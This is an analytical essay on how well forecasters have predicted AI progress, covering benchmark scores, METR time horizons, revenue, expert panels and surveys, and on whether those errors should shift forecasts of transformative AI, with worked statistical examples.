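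The error in FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on when they were submitted. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast submitted before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median submitted afterward was about 10% above it. An analyst who scored only one of these groups would conclude that forecasters had underestimated or overestimated progress, depending on the group.

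Some benchmarks also changed during the year. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or revised most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score of 72.6% measures something different from the opening 24.5%. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven original tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which were not tested, might have scored higher.

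Four further questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models, each in a different category. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It removed the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so that question has no answer. If the forecasts were calibrated and the decisions independent, all three increases would happen about 12% of the time, but one company made all three decisions, so they may not have been independent. The low biological forecast is more interesting than the combined result, because many forecasters had explicitly argued that models would give little real help to non-experts.

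The *AI 2027* scenario offers a comparison from the optimistic end. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's own authors, estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The forecasts look moderately or only slightly too fast depending on how much weight categories with many predictions get. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, even before that revision.

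### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covers benchmark scores, revenue, the help AI gives researchers, and public opinion. Its questions resolve at the end of December, so it has no final scores yet, but some provisional comparisons are possible.

Several of the most closely watched forecasts for the year concern the "time horizon" of AI systems, as calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One survey question asks how quickly the horizon will double. In a Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 53% chance to less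 than four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is within the range traders had considered slightly more likely than not.

One forecast from early 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains its author's median forecast that the horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model's was about five. The doubling rate since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and the author added a few more in case the recent acceleration was real. The forecast soon looked too low. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to 24, but METR used a new and harder set of tasks, so the two figures are difficult to compare.

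The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides the broadest set of recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of about 340 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute chooses questions it considers relevant to policy, and most of them concern 2027, 2030 or 2040. Few of the forecasts can be checked against results yet, and most of those that can are about benchmarks.

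Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, so the 2026 answer will be at least that high. A reader cautioned in the comments that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, which suggests a smaller advance than the jump in the top score.

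The best result on METR's time horizon for 80% success came close to the panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. In April and May 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in its report.

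In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more of the panel's forecasts with events up to October. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

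These forecasts were wrong, but a tally made before the year ends has a form of surprisingly-early bias. A forecast of the highest score by December can prove too low within weeks, while one that is too high can't be counted as wrong until December is over. For example, Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies may still turn out to be too high.

### A mathematical miss that may score as a success

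In August and September 2025, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

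Todd reports that an AI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of the seven, followed in November. The panel seems to have greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, but its score may not reflect this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution. Recognition requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof from late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve No. A forecast of 10% will then earn a Brier score of 0.01, which is close to perfect. The Clay institute took more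 than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would make the answer for 2030 No as well, and the panel's forecasts would then look slightly too high.

Many forecasters knew about the rule. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, cited the two-year wait when he put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median of 20%, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to a solution. Others gave low numbers because they thought the problems demanded conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI. The median therefore combines doubts that AI can solve the problems with doubts that a solution would satisfy the rule in time, and scoring it cannot separate the two.

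In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, Todd reports. That was about 28 years too late, though this is the sort of miss that people remember and repeat.

Strict criteria have had a similar effect on a policy question. In mid-2026 the panel's median date for the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union to restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds was 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The question therefore stayed open, even though the suspension is some evidence about whether governments will intervene.

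### The errors side by side

The table combines the data sets. "Too low" means that forecasters expected less than happened, and the 2026 results are provisional.

| Type of question | Forecasts made before 2023 | Forecasts made since late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Too low in the Metaculus tournament, Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament | AI Digest, for 2025: two almost exact, two too low, one too high. Expert panel, for 2026: too low |
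| Landmarks in mathematics | Olympiad gold: much too late | Millennium Prize problem: solved much sooner than most expected, but the panel's question is still open |
| Computing hardware | Too high | No results yet |
| Numbers of research papers | Too high | No results yet |
| Company finances | Slightly too high, within the range of chance | Revenue much too low for 2025 and too low for 2026 |
| Use of AI at work | No results | Somewhat too low |
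| OpenAI's danger ratings | No results | Three rises, with an average forecast of 52% |
| Public concern | No results | Too high |
| GDP and employment | No results | About right: no large effect |
| Mixed developments with a deadline | Too high: 17.5 expected, 11 happened | No results |

Most cells rest on very little evidence. The entries for hardware and research papers come from a single tournament, and the entry for public concern comes from a single question. The benchmark row has the most evidence. Forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark progress in both periods, though the 2025 survey is a partial exception.

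### Type, year or forecaster?

The type of question best explains the direction of the errors. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts from the same pool of people over the same few years were too low on benchmarks but too high on hardware and papers. In the 2025 survey, one group's forecasts for a single year were about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster change than occurred on most measures, but it predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Neither the year nor the choice of forecasters can explain opposite errors within one data set.

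Even so, forecasts on a given type of question do not always err in the same direction. Forecasts of economic indicators were a little too high before 2023, and forecasts of AI revenue have been far too low since. The world may have changed, or the economic category may cover different things, since the earlier questions were about the stock market value of large technology companies and the later ones were about the sales of young AI companies.

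The year seems to explain much of the variation within each question type. According to Todd, AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends, so they were all too low when the new trend continued. This fits the misses for 2026, which run in the same direction on programming, mathematics and revenue. Those misses may therefore be one large surprise about the pace of progress, counted several times.

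The choice of forecaster mostly affects the size of an error. In 2022, experts gave the four AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, but both groups' forecasts were too low. On the expert panel, the groups now barely differ. The medians for a Millennium Prize solution by 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%, while the middle half of the experts ranged from 10% to 50%. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed statistically significant differences, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than people who expected them later (p = 0.39). Only the general public differs clearly, expecting less progress than experts in 71% of the panel's comparisons.

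FrontierMath is a possible exception. The AI Digest forecasters expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most of the expert panel, answering months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Enthusiasm for AI may explain the gap, or the two groups may have had different information. The AI Digest organisers quoted OpenAI's own result of about 24% for o3, but Epoch AI's tests of the same model gave 18.7%.

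No data set contains forecasts from the same people on the same types of question over several years, which we would need to separate the three explanations. The expert panel could eventually provide this, since it is due to run until 2028 and has begun to repeat questions. The AI Digest survey repeats some topics, but anyone can join or leave it.

Question type is also confounded with how much room a quantity has left to rise. Of the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the 2025 survey, forecasters overestimated only SWE-bench Verified, which already stood at 72%. They expected it to climb towards its practical ceiling, but it stopped short. The largest underestimates were for scores that started low, where steady progress can look like a sudden leap. Todd admits missing this and now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters may misjudge benchmarks in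 general, or they may misjudge anything in the early part of a steep curve, including revenue. Questions about slow-moving benchmarks and fast-growing industries would help distinguish these explanations, but the record contains few of either.

Most of the panel's questions about the wider world have not yet resolved. The median expert expects AI to use 4% of US electricity in 2027, self-driving cars to provide 7.3% of the country's ride-hailing trips, and AI-discovered drugs to bring in 1.6% of sales of recently approved medicines. Until these questions resolve, the newest part of the record will consist mostly of forecasts about the quantities that have changed fastest.

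## Whether these errors can correct a forecast of transformative AI

Forecasters have recently missed in the same direction on programming, mathematics and revenue. Moving forecasts of transformative AI earlier to correct for these misses assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that someone who knows only what each question was about has no reason to expect a larger error, or one in the opposite direction, on any particular question. The influenza researchers came close to meeting this condition by correcting each forecast with errors from around the same week of other seasons. AI forecasters have no past errors from questions that similar to transformative AI. An economic upheaval is broader than a benchmark score, further away and harder to define, and it depends far more on people adopting the technology.

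### What different errors would do to one forecast

Take an invented forecast that puts the median arrival of transformative AI 14 years from now. The distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.8. If *m* is the median and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

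Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) / 0.8).

This gives 34% for ten years. Suppose benchmark results have typically arrived in half the time forecasters expected, while business adoption has taken 1.2 times as long.

| Errors used for the correction | New median | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 34% |
| Benchmarks (time × 0.5) | 7 years | 67% |
| Adoption (time × 1.2) | 16.8 years | 26% |
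| Equal mix of the two | 10.8 years | 46% |

The mix averages the logarithms of the two factors, so a halving and a doubling would cancel out. The combined factor is √(0.5 × 1.2), or about 0.77. The choice of errors moves the answer from 26% to 67% without any new evidence about transformative AI.

The correction also depends on whether the error is treated as a ratio or a difference. If forecasters expected a set of benchmark results in two years and the results came in one, the wait was half as long as expected, or one year shorter. Halving the 14 years gives a 67% chance within ten years, while subtracting one year gives 37%. Subtracting makes sense if a single advance brought everything forward by a year, and halving makes sense if the pace of progress has permanently doubled. It is hard to tell which happened from questions that run for only a year or two.

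### From one task to nearly all work

If an economic transformation requires many different abilities, it can't happen until AI has the last of them. Suppose it requires ten, and forecasters expect the last in 20 years. If the first nine arrive in half the expected time and the last arrives on schedule, the transformation still takes 20 years. The errors on the first nine justify an earlier forecast for the transformation only if whatever sped up those abilities also speeds up the last, for example because AI systems start doing the research it depends on.

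There is some evidence that AI progress spreads widely, at least among written tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that ability mostly rises gradually across many tasks rather than jumping suddenly on narrow sets of them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. This broad progress makes it more plausible that a forecasting error on one kind of text-based work will recur on another.

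The researchers chose tasks that language models could attempt, so the result doesn't extend to work such as wiring a house. Doing most tasks adequately also falls short of doing a whole job. Mertens and colleagues expect that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. If failures were independent, a model would complete 20 such tasks in a row 8% of the time at the lower rate and 54% of the time at the higher.

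### Two phrasings of full automation

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how unsettled forecasts of transformative AI are. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance of happening.

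| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecast dates for the two are so far apart. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Another is the order of the questions. Respondents were asked about occupations in general after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may well have led them to give later dates.

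Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so adoption should not explain the gap between the two dates. Some respondents may have considered it anyway, as the reviewers apparently did in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which describes the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability.

Even the way respondents expressed their uncertainty made a large difference. Half of them gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until that probability reached a fixed level. For every task, the first group's 50% point was 34 years away and the second's was 17. This difference from wording is as large as the halving that benchmark errors might suggest. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts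 of AI timelines?*, points out that turning the answers into a single curve takes several judgment calls. He proposes pooling the task and occupation answers and showing how widely respondents disagree.

One forecast from the latest wave of the survey, in December 2024, already looks far too late. The median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but by Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the wait was about 6% as long as expected. If the 2023 forecast for machines outdoing people at every task were wrong by the same proportion, its 24-year wait would shrink to about a year and a half, ending in early 2025. Machines had not outdone people at every task by then, so this error is far too large to apply to that forecast. The case is extreme and was chosen because it is famous, but it shows that the error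 on one hard task can be much larger than the error on all tasks together.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, advises readers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She says they are often a better reason to do more thorough analysis than to act on the exact numbers. Applying a correction factor to 2047 or 2116 would make those dates look more precise than they are.

### Habits learned on short questions

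Most scored AI questions ran for less than two years. Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that the habits that earn good scores on such questions may be wrong for longer ones. Forecasters climb the rankings by following the rule "Things will change more slowly than you think", which is good for predicting next month's news but may be bad over twenty years. A forecaster who absorbed the rule without noticing will find it hard to stop using it.

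His clearest example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. Until the catastrophe happens, the second forecaster has the better Brier score, so a platform that promotes people for accuracy promotes the wrong one. There is a 67% chance that this lasts at least 20 years. When the catastrophe happens, the first forecaster scores 0.96 for that year and the second scores 1, which reverses the ranking if it happens within about the first century.

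If Sempere is right, forecasters with good short-run records may still expect transformative AI much too late. But those who lost points in 2025 by doubting steep trends have learned to extend them, which could lead them to expect transformative AI too early if the trends later flatten.

The evidence on long-range forecasting is thin. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that expert predictions about world politics declined towards chance about five years out. He also cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and earned a respectable Brier score of 0.07. But the same habit of predicting no change probably scores well on variables that rarely change, so this result is little help in forecasting a possible upheaval. Forecasters who are skilled at short-range questions also disagree about the long run. Sempere's own group of forecasters expects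 much more from AI than the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament did. Within that tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk.

Rewards for accuracy can also bias answers to questions about transformative AI in a way that doesn't affect questions about next year's benchmark scores. Someone asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to answer no, because a prize for correctly answering yes would arrive when money was worth much less to them.

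### From capable AI to a changed economy

Whether transformative AI requires adoption depends partly on the definition. Karnofsky's general definition requires the economy and society to change, but AI that can do the work could meet his more detailed one even if nobody employs it. Errors in forecasts of capability therefore apply much more directly to forecasts that use the detailed definition.

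In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated AI's capabilities from their effects. They asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and told respondents that these scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists expected US growth of only 3.5% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. At those rates the economy doubles in about 20 years instead of 28, a large change but one with ample precedent in US history.

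Even if the benchmark errors convinced these economists that rapid progress was certain, their growth forecast would rise by only one percentage point, and they still wouldn't predict anything like an industrial revolution. The researchers also found that experts' disagreement about the economy of 2050 comes more from differing views on the effects of highly capable AI than from differing views on the pace of AI progress. Most of the disagreement is therefore about effects for which forecasters have almost no scored errors.

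The economists may be badly wrong about that step. Karger and colleagues review models in which AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and others in which automated research makes growth accelerate without limit. A correction learned from benchmarks can't show which of these models is right, because they differ in what happens after the benchmarks are solved.

Capability plays a bigger role in a newer survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared US adults with staff at the AI company Anthropic. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of what they now do at work. Only 5% of US workers said the same about their own jobs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to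 disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow, so better capability forecasts would remove much of their disagreement. Their shared belief about unemployment could still be wrong, and nobody has yet scored it.

Adoption also changes the work being measured. Sempere points out that nobody needs to automate an existing restaurant if they can design a new menu and a new kind of restaurant that are easier to automate. Similarly, portable music players didn't automate concert halls. Even if AI had transformed the economy, a question about the share of today's jobs that machines perform could therefore resolve No or be impossible to settle.

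### Why forty questions may be worth three

A long list of misses looks like strong evidence. But if every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* errors is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 40/12.7, or about 3. Adding more questions barely helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.3, or 3.3.

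In the invented example, benchmark results arrived in half the expected time. Suppose this was the average over 40 questions, and the logarithms of the individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors were independent, the 95% range for the lasting error would run from 0.39 to 0.64 times the expected wait, so forecasters would be underestimating benchmark progress. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the range would run from 0.21 to 1.21. The forecasters could then be expecting benchmark results to take nearly five times as long as they do, or expecting them slightly too soon.

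Errors in AI forecasts are probably correlated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that scores on the survey's mathematics and computer-use benchmarks closely track scores on its coding benchmarks, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. One guess by Todd, that progress would settle between its old and new trends, made his forecasts less accurate on several questions.

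If the faster trend since 2024 lasts for decades, it will bring forward transformative AI as well as benchmark scores, and a forecaster who missed it should change both forecasts. But the 40 misses then share a cause and count as a single observation, so their number doesn't show whether the trend will last. That depends on computing power, money and research methods.

### Which way the record leans

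The covariance identity implies that the scored questions make forecasters' underestimation of AI progress look too large if forecasters are more accurate on developments that nobody asked about, or overestimate them. The scored questions make it look too small if forecasters underestimate those developments even more.

Forecasting questions may exaggerate AI progress because a task with a clear score is easy both to put in a question and to train a model on. Epoch AI reports that many laboratories optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score. It adds that the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, unlike real AI research with its millions of lines of code. Progress on scored tasks should therefore be faster than progress on other tasks, and anyone who generalises from the scored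 tasks will expect too much.

Optimisation for benchmarks explains fast benchmark progress better than it explains forecasting errors, because it makes forecasters look too cautious only where they fail to allow for it. Forecasters know that laboratories optimise for benchmarks, and several gave this as a reason for high forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark in the 2025 survey on which the median forecast was clearly too high.

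The case for understatement is that people don't write questions about developments they consider absurd. Sempere suspects that the possibilities people consider for AI often don't include the true one, and cites the rise of large language models, which most observers failed to foresee. Even when somebody names the right possibility, others may dismiss it. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the recent progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

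But the record also omits far-fetched ideas that went nowhere. Imagine a thousand developments that nobody asked about, each of which forecasters would have given a 1% chance. If three of them happen, people will remember three surprises, even though forecasters would have expected ten. The missing part of the record would show underestimation only if well over ten happened, and nobody has made a list of such developments. The argument is sound about what could be missing, but it provides no estimate of the size or even the sign of the error.

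Revenue is the best evidence against the claim that the errors come only from optimised tests, because it depends on customers' willingness to pay, which laboratories can't train a model on as they can a test. In the 2025 survey, forecasters missed on revenue by more than on most benchmarks, and the outdated baseline explains only part of that. When errors on two such different quantities are in the same direction, a correction based on both is easier to defend than one based on benchmarks alone.

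The $30.4 billion a year that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning by the end of 2025 is still only about 0.1% of US annual output. Revenue can also grow fivefold when just a few industries, such as software, adopt AI quickly. Forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This is weak evidence against a wider correction, because people who expected transformative AI soon often made the same forecast. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, also wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

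The other reply is that one can discount biased evidence without discarding it. Divide the lasting error on benchmarks into a part that all AI forecasts share, with variance *V*(shared), and a part peculiar to benchmarks, with variance *V*(own). Let *V*(noise) be the sampling variance of the measured average. If one expected no particular error before seeing the record, and everything follows bell curves in logarithms, the share of the measured error to carry over is

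*w* = *V*(shared) / (*V*(shared) + *V*(own) + *V*(noise)).

If the first two variances are 0.16 each and the 40 correlated questions add noise of 0.64/3.15, or 0.20, then *w* is 0.31. The correction multiplies the 14 years by 0.5 to the power 0.31, or 0.81, instead of by 0.5. This lowers the median to 11.3 years and raises the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 34% to 44%. Someone who thinks benchmarks are much more peculiar, and sets *V*(own) at 0.64, carries over 16% of the error and gets a 39% chance.

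Both answers move in the direction of the benchmark errors, but by much less than the naive correction to 67%. The variances are guesses, since measuring them would require long records on many types of development. Making no correction is also a guess, because it amounts to setting *w* at zero.

Uncertainty about the correction should also widen the forecast, so a forecaster who can't tell which way the errors lean still has reason to give more probability to both very short and very long waits. Raising the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.0 while keeping the median at 14 years hardly changes the chance within ten years, from 34% to 37%. But it more than doubles the chance within three years, from 2.7% to 6.2%, and raises the chance of a wait longer than 40 years from 9% to 15%.

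### Forecasters who have already adjusted

Correcting a forecast for these errors is justified only to the extent that the forecaster hasn't already done so. Suppose that the person with the 14-year median had previously said 28 years, then halved that number after looking at the benchmark record. Halving the median again would count the same errors twice, and would raise the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 34% to 67% without any new evidence. If the forecaster had made only half of the adjustment, measured in logarithms, the right correction would be to multiply the median by about 0.71, which would raise the chance to about 50%.

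Todd, for example, says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His errors from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to his current forecasts.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a harder case. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence, collected in April and May. The definition requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance,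 with a median year of 2047.

Experts' median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if AGI arrives this century, which they gave an 80% chance. The overall chance is therefore 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 20% by 2039, and the overall median is around 2057, later than the often-quoted 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The institute's report is also not fully consistent about what counts as AGI. Its detailed definition uses the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard.

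The panel had begun to adjust its forecasts. Respondents rated AI's likely impact in 2040 on a ten-point scale in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, initially the more sceptical group, moved about twice as far. The panel hadn't forecast the date of AGI before, so nobody can tell how many years of correction the 2050 forecast already includes.

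The same survey suggests that the adjustment was incomplete for software. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters put this at 2028. The best model's time horizon reached three hours and six minutes in May 2026. Even if that horizon doubled every 7.2 months, half as fast as METR estimates, it would pass eight hours in the spring of 2027, about three years before the experts' median date.

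Halving the wait would move the panel's 2050 forecast to 2038, but this assumes that the panel is equally wrong about everything that separates a good programmer from an AI that can do nearly all office work. Subtracting only the three years gives 2047, which assumes that the panel is right about all of it. The experts evidently see about 20 years of further obstacles between eight-hour software tasks and AGI, and an error on the first four years is weak evidence about the next 20.

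At the other extreme, some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress adjusted at once. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes their reaction to a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had greatly underestimated this effect. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

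They then changed their forecasts. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, whereas the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of something no more demanding by 2039. One of their methods keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate, so its result already accounts for the surprise. Moving their dates earlier because of the November surprise would count it twice. The panel answered six months before that estimate appeared, so the surprise is still new evidence when adjusting its forecasts.

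## Drawing and weighting questions to reduce the bias

Besides discounting the benchmark errors, researchers could make the record itself less lopsided, either by reweighting the questions that already have answers or by choosing future questions differently.

### Reweighting the questions that exist

The easiest remedy is to report errors separately for each type of question, along with the number of questions behind each figure, as Prieto did for the Metaculus tournament. Someone who cares about business adoption can then use only the errors for adoption questions. This keeps the figures relevant to each reader, but those for types with few questions are noisy, and there is no overall measure of accuracy.

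An analyst who wants an overall answer can use inverse-probability weighting, a method from survey statistics that weights each question in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If question writers covered one in 25 adoption developments, each scored adoption question represents 25 developments. The table applies this method to the earlier invented example, now with 1,000 developments and 100 scored questions.

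| Type | Developments | Scored questions | Chance of selection | Weight | Average error in years | Questions × weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | 200 | 70 | 35% | 2.86 | −2 | −400 |
| Adoption by businesses | 500 | 20 | 4% | 25 | +1 | +500 |
| Physical tasks | 300 | 10 | 3.3% | 30 | +1.5 | +450 |

The last column sums to 550. Dividing by 1,000 developments gives an average error of 0.55 years late, which is the true figure for the target population. Without the weights, the average error for the same questions would be 1.05 years early.

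The method works in this example because the number of developments of each type is known. Nobody has such a count for AI. An analyst who thought that benchmark results made up half of all developments, adoption 30% and physical tasks 20% would get a result of 0.4 years early from the same 100 questions. Weighting also can't correct for selection within a type. If question writers picked the 70 benchmarks that laboratories were competing over, scores on the other 130 may have risen much more slowly.

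Rare question types get very large weights. In the table, the 30 questions on adoption and physical tasks carry 80% of the total weight. If errors varied by similar amounts in every type, the weighted average would be only about as precise as an average of 45 equally weighted questions. If there were only one question on physical tasks, the average would be far less precise, because that question would have a weight of 300. If its event came ten years late, the average would rise from 0.55 to 3.1 years. Analysts often cap such weights, which makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias.

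A type that nobody asked about has a selection chance of zero, so weighting can't correct for its absence. Suppose again that a fifth of all developments are surprises that arrive ten years early. The true average is then 1.56 years early, but the weighted average of the scored questions is still 0.55 years late.

Weighting can also make the result less relevant, because it gives the most influence to subjects that question writers neglected, sometimes for good reason.

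### A test with known chances of selection

Researchers can know the chances of selection if they build the world that the questions are about. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 AI models to forecast events in simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv. The researchers let five computer-controlled civilizations play eight games up to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If one civilization captured another's city in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability of that event was 30%. The models made their forecasts from a report on the game at turn 60. Their score was the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so a perfect forecaster would score 0.

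The researchers generated 23,241 usable yes-or-no questions. For their "mid-range" set, they took events with true probabilities between 5% and 95% and divided that range into five equal bands. They drew 30 questions from each band for each of five later turns, or 750 in all, while balancing the kinds of event. Most candidates had probabilities near the ends of the range, so a question near 50% was more likely to be selected than one near 10%.

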